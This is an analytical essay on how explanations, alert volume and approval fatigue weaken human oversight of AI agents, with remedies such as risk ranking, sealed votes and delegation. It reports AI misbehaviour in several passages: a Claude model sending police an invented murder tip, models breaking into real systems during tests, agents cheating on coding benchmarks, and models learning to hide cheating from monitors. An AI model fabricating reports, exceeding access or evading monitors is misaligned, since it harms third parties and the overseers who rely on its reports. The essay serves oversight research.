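Language models can argue fluently for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how this affects people who mostly can't check the answer themselves. High school graduates judged answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from India's entrance exam for elite engineering colleges. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgment.

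The study had five groups of about 25 people. One group saw only the answers, and each of the other four also saw one kind of explanation.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Answer and argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
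| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

(The published accuracy figures don't exactly match the acceptance rates, but the differences are small.)

The paper's figures suggest that reasoning traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw a trace accepted many more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. Yet the paper calls both traces and one-sided arguments "persuasive but not informative". It also says that traces increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but this share was lower for people who saw a trace (41.9%) than for people who saw only the answer (47.3%).

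The one-sided argument fits the description a little better because it raised the false acceptance rate from 54.2% to 58.0%, but it raised the acceptance of right answers by much more. The two-sided explanation had the lowest false acceptance rate, and people were as accurate overall with it as with the trace.

Most of these differences could easily be due to chance. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, so the gap between two groups has a standard error of about 7 points, even if we treat one person's judgments as independent. The two-sided explanation lowered the false acceptance rate by about one standard error. The trace raised the acceptance of right answers by about two standard errors, which is stronger evidence but not conclusive. The paper's main text reports no significance tests.

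The best kind of explanation also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose 90% of its answers were right and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. Their accuracy would then be 72% with the trace and 66% with the two-sided explanation. The two-sided explanation would be better only if accepting a wrong answer were more than about nine times as bad as rejecting a right one. These estimates are rough, because people would probably accept more answers if they knew the AI was usually right.

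Bansal and colleagues had tried an earlier form of two-sided explanation, which also gave evidence for the AI's second choice, but it made no significant difference to accuracy. They also tried showing the second side only when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve, because doubting the AI more helps only if people doubt its wrong answers more than its right ones. Two-sided explanations are promising, but there is little evidence that they reduce false acceptance.

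### Flaws that readers miss

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied whether people notice bad reasoning in an AI's chain of thought. Each of 800 people saw a picture, a description of a social situation, the AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the chain of thought behind it. The researchers had edited many of the chains to remove an important step or to add a contradiction or a made-up detail. They asked each person whether the reasoning contained an error.

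People noticed 69.0% of the contradictions and 66.3% of the invented details, but only 39.4% of the omissions. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the reasoning chains that had none, so some of the omissions they appeared to catch were probably lucky guesses. A reader can see a contradiction on the page, but has to know what the reasoning should contain to notice a missing step. Some readers may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to state.

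Omissions were also the most common flaw in unedited reasoning. Park and colleagues examined reasoning chains from six models and found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of the chains. The same models were worse at detecting omissions than the other flaws, so using an AI reviewer may not solve the problem.

Confident wording made readers less critical. When the researchers added phrases such as "without doubt", the share of people who reported an error fell from 47.0% to 40.5%. With hedged wording, it was 50.4%. The effect is modest, but it is good evidence that tone matters because the researchers assigned the wording at random. People trusted the AI as much with confident wording as with neutral wording, so a survey about trust would not have shown the effect.

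On a seven-point scale, people who missed an error rated their trust at 3.12 on average, close to the 3.23 of people who read a sound reasoning chain. Those who spotted an error averaged 1.99. Flawed reasoning therefore lowers people's trust only if they notice the flaw. The experiment can't show whether a flawed chain is worse than no explanation, because nobody saw the verdict alone.

People's ratings of whether a trace was helpful are also a poor guide to whether it helped them judge answers correctly. In the exam experiment, when people called a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. People may have disliked some traces because the reasoning was visibly poor, in which case the traces they called unhelpful did help them catch errors.

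### Longer and better organised reasoning

Organising reasoning traces better might help people catch flaws that they miss in ordinary ones. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) split a model's reasoning into steps that readers could check one at a time. Each step repeated the information it needed, which made the reasoning about three times as long. Eighty people each checked four answers, two of them wrong, to school mathematics problems, using either the new format or an ordinary chain of thought.

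People rated the new format as easier to use and more useful, but they judged only 62% of the answers correctly, compared with 68% for people who read an ordinary chain. Of the 37 people with the new format, 13 correctly identified at least one wrong answer, compared with 24 of the 43 others. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, so the experiment shows only that people can find a format much more useful without getting better at judging answers, not that the format did harm. Schröppel suggests the extra length may have cancelled out the benefit of clearer steps.

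In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats for reasoning traces. They put a single error into some correct traces and asked 50 people whether each trace contained an error and, if so, where.

| Format of the reasoning | People who preferred it | Errors located | False alarms on correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
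| Ordinary chain of thought | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Chain chosen by a vote among several | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan followed by a solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was one of the worst for locating errors. People most often chose the series of smaller problems as the best format for critical evaluation, but it produced the most false alarms.

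The paper claims more than such a small experiment can support. The most popular format beat the ordinary chain of thought by only two votes, 13 to 11. The false alarm rates come from roughly 25 traces per format, so 7.7% and 20.8% are about two and five mistakes. Each person also saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, so a correct trace could reveal the error in another. On factual questions, the researchers put errors into only two of the formats, so the comparison isn't perfectly even.

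Despite these problems, the gap in locating errors (95.5% versus 57.1%) is large enough to take seriously. Together with Schröppel's result, it suggests that developers should test whether a new format helps reviewers catch more errors, not just ask reviewers whether they like it.

### When checking costs less than redoing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) provide the best evidence that explanations can help, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people who accept wrong answers are often sensibly trading some accuracy for less effort, because checking takes work and the AI is usually right.

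Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time, and accepting a wrong answer wastes 10 minutes later. Accepting every answer unchecked then wastes an average of 2 minutes per answer. If redoing a hard task takes 3 minutes and catches every error, it takes longer than accepting everything unchecked. If checking a clear explanation takes half a minute and exposes 90% of errors, the average total is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.7 minutes per answer.

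| Task and explanation | Accept unchecked | Check the explanation | Redo the task | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, clear explanation | 2 | 0.7 | 3 | Check |
| Hard task, explanation that takes 2.5 minutes to check | 2 | 2.7 | 3 | Accept |
| Hard task, explanation that exposes only 10% of errors | 2 | 2.3 | 3 | Accept |
| Easy task that takes half a minute, clear explanation | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Redo |
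| As in the second row, but errors waste 20 minutes | 4 | 2.9 | 3 | Check |

In this model, an explanation reduces false acceptance only if it makes checking the best choice for a reviewer who would otherwise have accepted the answer unchecked. It makes no difference on the easy task, because the reviewer would have redone it anyway. It also makes no difference if checking takes almost as long as redoing the task, or if explanations for wrong answers look as good as those for right ones.

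Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these ideas with 731 people who had to find the correct exit from a maze. An AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so people could find the error by following the line.

The drawn route reduced false acceptance in the largest mazes but made no detectable difference in the small and medium ones. When the AI gave the same route as written directions, people had to trace it through the maze themselves, and they accepted about as many wrong answers as they did with no explanation. Paying people $0.50 instead of $0.01 for each correct answer also reduced false acceptance, as the last row of the table would suggest.

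In one version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made the error obvious. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. With so few people, the true rate may not be zero, but the result shows that people don't blindly follow an AI when they can easily see that it is wrong.

The exam experiment by Palod and colleagues at least partly fits this account. On problems that people said they couldn't solve, a reasoning trace raised accuracy from 46.7% to 58.9%. On problems they said they already knew how to solve, accuracy was 80.0% without an explanation and 63.6% with a trace. The trace seems to have made people less accurate on these problems, which the effort of checking can't explain by itself, but this comparison rests on few judgments.

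An explanation can do harm if it persuades people that they don't need to check. Suppose a reviewer glances at a fluent explanation and concludes that the AI is wrong only 4% of the time, when the true figure is still 20%. Accepting the answer now seems to waste only 0.4 minutes on average, while checking even a clear explanation seems to take 0.54 minutes, so the reviewer stops checking and accepts every error. If the reviewer treats the explanation as a second opinion, this is a form of correlation neglect.

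### Explanations that lead to evidence

The maze experiments may overstate how much explanations help. A route that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is correct, but a few paragraphs of reasoning about a medical or legal question usually don't prove that the answer is correct. Every wrong route also contained a visible mistake, whereas a model's reasoning trace may leave out what led to its answer. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together than either does alone, because explanations don't help people verify the answer.

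Giving people access to evidence may work better than giving them explanations. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared a language model's explanations with passages from a search engine in an experiment where 80 people checked factual claims. People relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong. Si and colleagues concluded that explanations may not be a reliable substitute for reading the passages, especially when mistakes are serious.

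In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that adding sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones. Explanations alone increased reliance on both, according to a summary of the experiment in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). Kim and colleagues add that sources presumably won't help if they are low-quality or the links don't work. Inconsistencies within an explanation also reduced reliance on wrong answers, so a tool that edits them out to make the text read better could remove a useful warning.

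For someone reviewing a coding agent's work, a test they can run or a link to the exact line that changed might serve the same purpose as the route through the maze. Either gives them much more to check than a written assurance that the change is safe.

### Which explanations are most likely to do harm?

The clearest warning sign is an answer that the reader can't check with reasonable effort. When Vasconcelos and colleagues varied how hard it was to check the AI's route, how often people accepted wrong answers changed as the researchers had predicted. A confident tone is also a warning sign with good experimental support, although its effect was smaller.

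The case against one-sided explanations is weaker. They make people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, but nobody has shown convincingly that adding the other side solves the problem. The effect of length is also hard to judge, because the experiments that made explanations longer also changed their structure or format. One-sidedness and length may matter mainly because they make checking harder. Readers have to think of the objections to a one-sided argument themselves, and they have more text to search for a flaw when an argument is long.

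Nearly all of this evidence comes from short problems with a single answer. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) describes an ongoing study that compares ordinary chat, chat with the raw reasoning, and a workspace that links each claim to its source. The study will measure how often people accept incorrect advice and how often they reject correct advice. An agent that works for hours produces far more reasoning than anyone read in the experiments so far, so an overseer may first have to decide which parts to read.

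## What happens when alerts and logs exceed what people can read?

Much of what AI systems record goes unread. Blackwell's guarantee assumes that an overseer can ignore a useless signal without effort. That assumption fails in a long queue of alerts, because the overseer has to open an alert to find out whether it is useful.

### Attention as a budget

The economist Christopher Sims developed a theory of such limits called rational inattention. In Sims's *Implications of Rational Inattention* (2003), people can find out anything they like but can take in only so much at a time, so they choose what to pay attention to. Sims measures what they take in by how far it reduces their uncertainty. If the probability that an action is harmful is p, the uncertainty in bits is

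H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Uncertainty, measured in bits, is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 when the answer is certain. In the approve-or-block example, the overseer's uncertainty about each action starts at 0.72 bits. Reading the log lowers it to 0.36 on average, while reading the faulty dashboard lowers it only to 0.65. An overseer who can't take in everything should focus where attention is most likely to change an important decision, and handle the rest by a fixed rule.

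Extra information harms people with limited attention when they can't tell what to skip without first attending to it. Limited attention alone doesn't cause this harm, since people in Sims's model can ignore a new source and keep attending to what they did before.

### A queue of 101 alerts

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, one of which is harmful. A detector flags 99% of harmful actions and 1% of safe ones, so it produces about 100 false alerts and, almost always, one real one. A reviewer has time to check 20 of these 101 alerts and picks them at random. The chance of finding the harmful action is

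0.99 × 20/101 ≈ 20%

Now the company connects another feed, which adds 300 false alerts to the same list:

0.99 × 20/401 ≈ 5%

Extra information has cut the reviewer's chance of success by three quarters, even though the reviewer works alone, makes no errors of judgement and faces an agent that doesn't react to monitoring. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, because a reviewer who read every alert would catch the harmful action 99% of the time, whether the queue held 101 alerts or 401. But this reviewer reads only 20, and so has less information than before, although the company has more. Twenty alerts from the long queue are a noisy copy of 20 from the short one, since anyone could produce them by randomly replacing about three quarters of the short queue's alerts with false ones.

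Labeling each alert with its source would undo the damage, because the reviewer could skip the new feed. Ranking the alerts by risk can do much better. Suppose the detector also gives each alert a risk score, which is high for 80% of the harmful actions it flags and 10% of the safe ones, and that every alert from the new feed scores low.

| Queue | Chance that the reviewer checks the harmful action |
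|---|---|
| 101 alerts in random order | 20% |
| 401 alerts in random order | 5% |
| 401 alerts, with the detector's alerts on top | 20% |
| 101 alerts, highest risk first | 81% |
| 401 alerts, highest risk first | 80% |

With good ranking, the 300 extra alerts do almost no harm. But if a tenth of the new feed's alerts also scored high, the chance in the last row would fall to 39%.

Even a useful feed can make review worse if the queue is unsorted. Suppose the new feed flags half of all harmful actions and 3% of safe ones, and its errors are independent of the detector's. If the reviewer checks alerts in random order, the chance of checking the harmful action is still only 5%. But only about three safe actions are flagged by both sources. A reviewer who starts with the actions that both flag, then turns to the detector's other alerts, has a 58% chance of checking the harmful one. The same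 feed can therefore cut the reviewer's chance to a quarter of what it was or nearly triple it, depending on the order of the list.

The company could also pay for more staff time to check alerts. At five minutes per alert, one extra employee could check the original queue in about eight and a half hours, but the longer queue would take more than 33 hours.

### Hospital alarms and rare targets

Hospitals had this problem long before AI agents existed. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned in *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) that between 85% and 99% of alarm signals required no clinical action. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that with each additional reminder an electronic records system showed in a single visit, primary care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept one. Clinicians accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats,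 but their overall workload made no clear difference. This suggests that poor sorting was a large part of the problem, since the system could have suppressed repeats without hiding anything new.

False alerts also make real ones a smaller share of all alerts, and people often miss rare things even when they look straight at them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30% as the share of images containing one fell from 50% to 1%.

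*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer "absent", but their ability to distinguish targets from other things stayed about the same. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable difference from novices. The true effect may be smaller than the reported average, because small studies found the largest effects and more than half of the eligible results lacked the data needed to include them.

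Being readier to answer "absent" isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose each image gives the viewer an impression of strength x, which averages 0 without a target and 3 with one, and varies around those averages with a standard deviation of 1. If a share p of images contains a target, and a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the viewer should answer "present" when x is above

t = 1.5 + ⅓ ln[(1 − p) / (pk)]

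When half the images contain a target and both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1.5 and the viewer misses 7% of targets. When only 1% of images contain a target, the threshold rises to 3.03 and the viewer misses 51%. A viewer who wanted to make as few errors as possible should therefore miss even more than the 30% that Wolfe's participants missed. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should stay at 1.5. In this model, missing 30% makes sense only if a miss is about five times as bad as a false alarm, which seems far too low for a cancer or a deleted database.

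Accurate feedback can make people miss more rare targets. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, the shift towards answering "absent" was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. The shift is also hard to reverse. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tested, including working in pairs and answering more slowly. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of images in which targets were common and giving feedback on those, but it also produced more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which forced delays did reduce the effect, so people may sometimes miss rare targets because they stop looking too soon.

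About 1% of the original alerts were real, and the extra feed reduced that share to 0.25%. If the reviewer also dismisses 30% of the real alerts they open, the chance of catching the harmful action falls from 20% to 14% in the short queue. It could fall further in the long queue, where real alerts are rarer. Ranking might help with this problem too, because about 7% of the high-scoring alerts are real.

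### Approving almost everything

Users of coding agents face a similar stream of mostly harmless requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, users were accepting 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

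A high approval rate doesn't prove people are careless, since a careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were fine. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, which suggests they read some things. But people may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

In a more informative experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one permission request per coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check that uses an AI model to decide whether an action is safe blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers blocked only six commands that the check allowed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%.

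Anthropic was testing its own product, and the company benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions. The testers worked in a prepared environment, where a mistake couldn't destroy anything of their own. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. Even if real users are several times better at catching dangerous commands, they would still miss many.

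For an individual user, approving requests without reading them may be a sensible use of time. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, approving it leads to 10 hours of repairs, and careful reading catches 90% of such requests. Reading a request saves an average of 0.001 × 0.9 × 10 hours of repairs, or about 32 seconds. If only one in 10,000 is dangerous, reading saves about 3 seconds, which is hardly enough time to read the request. This is rational inattention in Sims's sense. When the agent can damage systems that other people depend on, skipping the reading no longer makes sense for them, because they bear some of the loss while the user saves the time.

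Frequent permission requests can also lead people to remove the check. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run some commands without asking. Most of those rules were so broad that they allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

The main fault here seems to be poor sorting. A request to list some files and a request to delete a database appear in the same kind of prompt box, so the user has to read both to tell them apart. Anthropic's automatic check sorts actions in two stages. On 10,000 actions by its own employees' agents, a quick first filter wrongly flagged 850 (8.5%). A slower model then re-examined the flagged actions and reduced the false alarms to 40 (0.4%). A person with time to check 40 alerts would have about a 4% chance of finding a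 single dangerous action among them after the quick filter alone, and about an 81% chance after both stages.

The extra stage also dismisses some real dangers. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic says that switching to the automatic check is arguably a step backwards for somebody who carefully reads every request.

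The AI model doing the checking can also have too much to read. It performed worse on these cases when Anthropic included the agent's own messages and tool output than when it saw only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to present its actions favourably, but the test doesn't separate these two explanations.

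### What developers check instead

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 relied on four shortcuts when they reviewed an agent's finished work.

Some participants read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. This saves a lot of reading, but participants also said that agents drift off course during long sessions. Others relied on test results instead of reading the code, because a failed test shows where to look. This is an efficient way to choose what to read if the tests are good, but it is much less safe if the agent can tamper with them or wrote them from the same misunderstanding that produced the code.

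Many users skimmed the agent's output and explanations for anything odd. One checked the names and inputs of each function before accepting the code, and another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change. Skimming can catch a missing component but is a poor way to find a subtle error in one that looks normal.

They also tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know well. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that it all "looked legit". The risk in that case came from the developer's lack of knowledge to judge the code, not from overload or reading too little. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and treated their agreement as a sign of accuracy, which could be correlation neglect if both models make the same mistakes.

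Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Agents produce more code than people can comfortably read, and reviewers may have to reread all of it after each correction in case the agent has changed something else. Participants also paid closer attention when the stakes were higher. One approved every line of code that colleagues would depend on, while others let agents run freely on prototypes. Rational inattention predicts roughly this behavior, which works as long as developers can tell in advance which jobs are dangerous.

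The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to review the result instead of monitoring the work live. This approach may work less well for agents that run for many hours, because there is more to review at the end and errors have more time to spread.

### Does overseeing wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at overseeing them, or that "oversight degrades the overseer". During a session, users pursue their own goal while approving one request after another, and their attention fades. Over time, they do less of the underlying work themselves and lose the skills they need to judge it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of skill as an irony of automation, because the people who must step in when a machine fails have had the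 least practice.

Mitchell and colleagues add that tired reviewers could make the agents worse. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. This worry is reasonable because Anthropic's testers approved 95% of dangerous commands late in a session, so their approval was very weak evidence that a command was safe.

The testers' decline from 17% to 5% could reflect either fading attention or the low-prevalence effect. Someone who has just seen 50 harmless requests has good reason to expect another, however alert they are. A break would help a tired reviewer but might do nothing for one who has learned to expect no danger. Anthropic's published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

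The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from other kinds of work or from people's own accounts. They mention a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model's help, but that doesn't show they would be worse at supervising an agent. Mitchell and colleagues also call for more research on how the effect varies between settings.

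Mitchell and colleagues respond to two objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives users results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while a long plan is under way. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that better tools would help, but say that reading explanations takes the same attention that oversight exhausts, and that no interface can fully prevent fatigue in long sessions. They are right that adding explanations doesn't give people more time to read them. But in the queue example, good sorting raised the reviewer's chance from 20% to 81% without any extra reading, so tools that reduce the number of decisions could help much more than tools that explain each one.

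### Records that nobody had read

A complete log doesn't help until a person or program finds the entries that matter. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test on randomly chosen web pages, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented witness account of a real murder. The police system's notification email went to spam. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until the company found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later.

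Anthropic had a record of the tip all along, so more logging would not have revealed it any sooner. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the company's report, Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". That condition suggests that the existing monitoring couldn't be relied on to pick such actions out of the records it already collects.

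*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes another late discovery, to which volume and poor sorting both contributed. Anthropic was looking for tests in which Claude had broken into real systems. It had about 141,000 transcripts to check and wanted to report quickly, so it used an automated search, which led it to three incidents. But the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed these transcripts only in August, while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

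Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to read the whole collection and 77 years to read the flagged part. The result therefore depends on how well the scan and Claude's review sort the transcripts. Claude models also produced the transcripts, and similar models tend to make similar mistakes.

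## How can overseers be informed without these harms?

Some of these harms come from how people handle evidence, and others from how colleagues or AI models react to it, so they need different remedies. Hiding an AI's prediction may help a reviewer who would misuse it, but it does nothing about a model that has learned to write innocent-looking reasoning. Researchers have tested some remedies on people or real logs, and have studied others only through calculations.

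### Giving each case to a person or to the AI

If people are bad at combining an AI's evidence with their own, an organisation can stop asking them to do it. Agarwal and colleagues used their radiology data to work out who should decide each case: the AI, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The choice depends only on the AI's prediction, so a program could make it before anybody opens the X-ray.

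The researchers weighed the harm from wrong decisions against about $10 of a radiologist's time per patient. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if missing the condition costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51%, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with sending every patient to an unaided radiologist, the most accurate policy makes fewer costly errors and saves $4.90 of radiologist time per patient.

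The policy works because the AI and the radiologists do well on different cases. When the AI is confident that a condition is absent, it does better than a radiologist who sees its prediction, and seeing the prediction doesn't save the radiologist time. When the AI is unsure, radiologists do better than the AI, but seeing its prediction makes them worse. If radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own evidence correctly, they should decide many more cases with the AI's help.

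Nobody has tried this policy in a hospital. It deals with one condition at a time, and radiologists who knew they were getting only the difficult cases might read them differently. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied a similar policy in an online fact-checking experiment. The best policy there also automated the cases where the AI was confident. It did show people the AI's prediction on the rest, but this had negligible benefit.

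Delegation has a weakness when the AI itself needs checking, because its own confidence determines whether anyone checks it. In this invented example, the AI is confident in 60% of cases.

| Who decides | Errors when the AI is confident | Errors when it is unsure | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| AI alone | 2% | 40% | 17.2% |
| Person who sees the AI's answer | 6% | 23% | 12.8% |
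| AI if confident, otherwise person alone | 2% | 20% | 9.2% |

If the AI is actually wrong in 15% of its confident cases, the policy in the last row has a 17% error rate, which is worse than using people for every case. A person can detect this by checking 50 randomly chosen confident cases and raising an alarm if four or more are wrong. This check has a 95% chance of detecting the 15% error rate, and a 2% chance of a false alarm if the true rate is 2%, assuming the person recognises every error.

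### Asking for the reviewer's judgement first

A milder remedy is to show reviewers the AI's answer only after they have recorded their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with two other designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. One made them wait for the suggestion, and the other made them click to see it. The 199 participants chose ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with ordinary explanations, but didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

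But a reviewer who has already committed to an answer may also resist good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The extra step didn't make them slower.

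Making reviewers less willing to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, raises their accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than half the time, by the same arithmetic as for persuasive explanations. Asking reviewers to make their own judgement first therefore suits those who accept too many of the AI's answers, but may harm those who already give the AI too little weight.

Recording a judgement also does not stop people from counting shared evidence twice. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' designs, radiologists always read the X-ray without the AI before reading it with the AI, and the researchers found no sign that the order affected the quality of their readings. The estimates that showed double-counting included data from this design.

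A program can also combine an overseer's recorded judgement with the AI's prediction. The radiology model implies that an ideal combination would have reduced the average error by about a third, whereas radiologists who combined the two themselves gained nothing on average. A hospital would need past cases with reliable diagnoses to fit a formula for combining them, and would have to refit it whenever the AI changed.

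### Collecting votes before people confer

A group of reviewers can use a sealed vote, in which each records a decision before seeing an automated verdict or the others' votes. The organisation then keeps information that it would lose if everyone followed the same source.

In the earlier example of eleven independent reviewers, the majority is right 92.2% of the time with sealed votes, compared with 75% when everyone follows the verdict. The organisation can raise this to 93.1% by using the verdict only when a single vote separates the two sides. With three reviewers, this is the best possible rule from that example.

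The experts in Faas and colleagues' workshops wanted to exchange views with other overseers. Overseers can still do this after casting sealed votes, and the organisation can keep the original votes to see whether discussion improves on them. But sealed votes can't make reviewers independent if they have all read the same AI-written summary. At least one of them would need to work from the original records or from a separate test.

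### Showing less and choosing it well

When reviewers have more to read than time allows, it helps to choose what they see. In Guo and Spiess's housing simulation, showing ten well-chosen facts about each home worked better than showing 43. It also reduced the simulated reader's loss by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. Their method shows original facts instead of a newly written summary, so a language model could choose what to highlight without being able to invent anything, although it could still mislead by leaving things out.

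A tool that highlights known dangers won't help with a kind of misbehaviour nobody has thought of. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool for finding such behaviour in agents' logs. The tool splits the logs into single actions and has a language model describe each one without the details of the task. It then places similar descriptions close together on a map and marks the areas where one group of logs, such as those from one model, has unusually many actions. A person looks at a few actions from these areas and decides whether they are a problem.

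The researchers tested the tool on more than 63,000 actions from agents doing coding tasks. The table shows how many actions a reviewer would have to read, on average, before reaching the first confirmed case of misbehaviour.

| Logs | In the tool's order | In random order |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 on the Commit0 benchmark | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-5 on tasks it could pass only by cheating | 4 | 91 |
| iQuest on the SWE-bench benchmark | 3 | 29 |

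In Commit0, agents have to rewrite code removed from a project. Using the tool, the researchers found that agents could recover the original code from the project's saved history, a flaw nobody had reported. After the maintainers fixed it, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 percentage points each. An automated judge might well have missed the flaw. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent exploiting a similar flaw in SWE-bench, it classified the action as a routine step until they told it about the problem.

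Poor sorting can be worse than random order. When the actions in the iQuest logs were grouped another way, it took an average of 87 readings to reach the first case, compared with 29 in random order, though the results varied widely between runs. Zhong and colleagues measured only the time to the first discovery, not how much misbehaviour a reviewer would miss. The tool looks for differences between groups, so a form of cheating that every model uses equally often wouldn't stand out.

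### Keeping monitors out of training

Developers can leave a monitor's verdicts out of the reward, so that the model doesn't learn to evade the monitor, and still use those verdicts to fix the task. Commit0's maintainers removed the saved history, which ended the cheating without penalising any model for revealing it.

But developers can reintroduce the pressure when they choose between models. Suppose every version of a model cheats, and one in 20 hides it well enough to pass a final check. A developer who submits one version has a 5% chance of releasing a model that hides its cheating. A developer who can submit up to ten versions and releases the first that passes has a 40% chance. Keeping a separate monitor for the final check helps only if developers limit how often they retry, or respond to a failure by finding the cause. Nobody seems to have published a test of how quickly such a monitor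 becomes less useful.

### Promising not to look

The technician in Prat's model would follow their tests if they trusted the principal to look only at results, or at no more than two out of every seven repairs. A promise alone isn't enough, because the principal gains by breaking it once the work is done.

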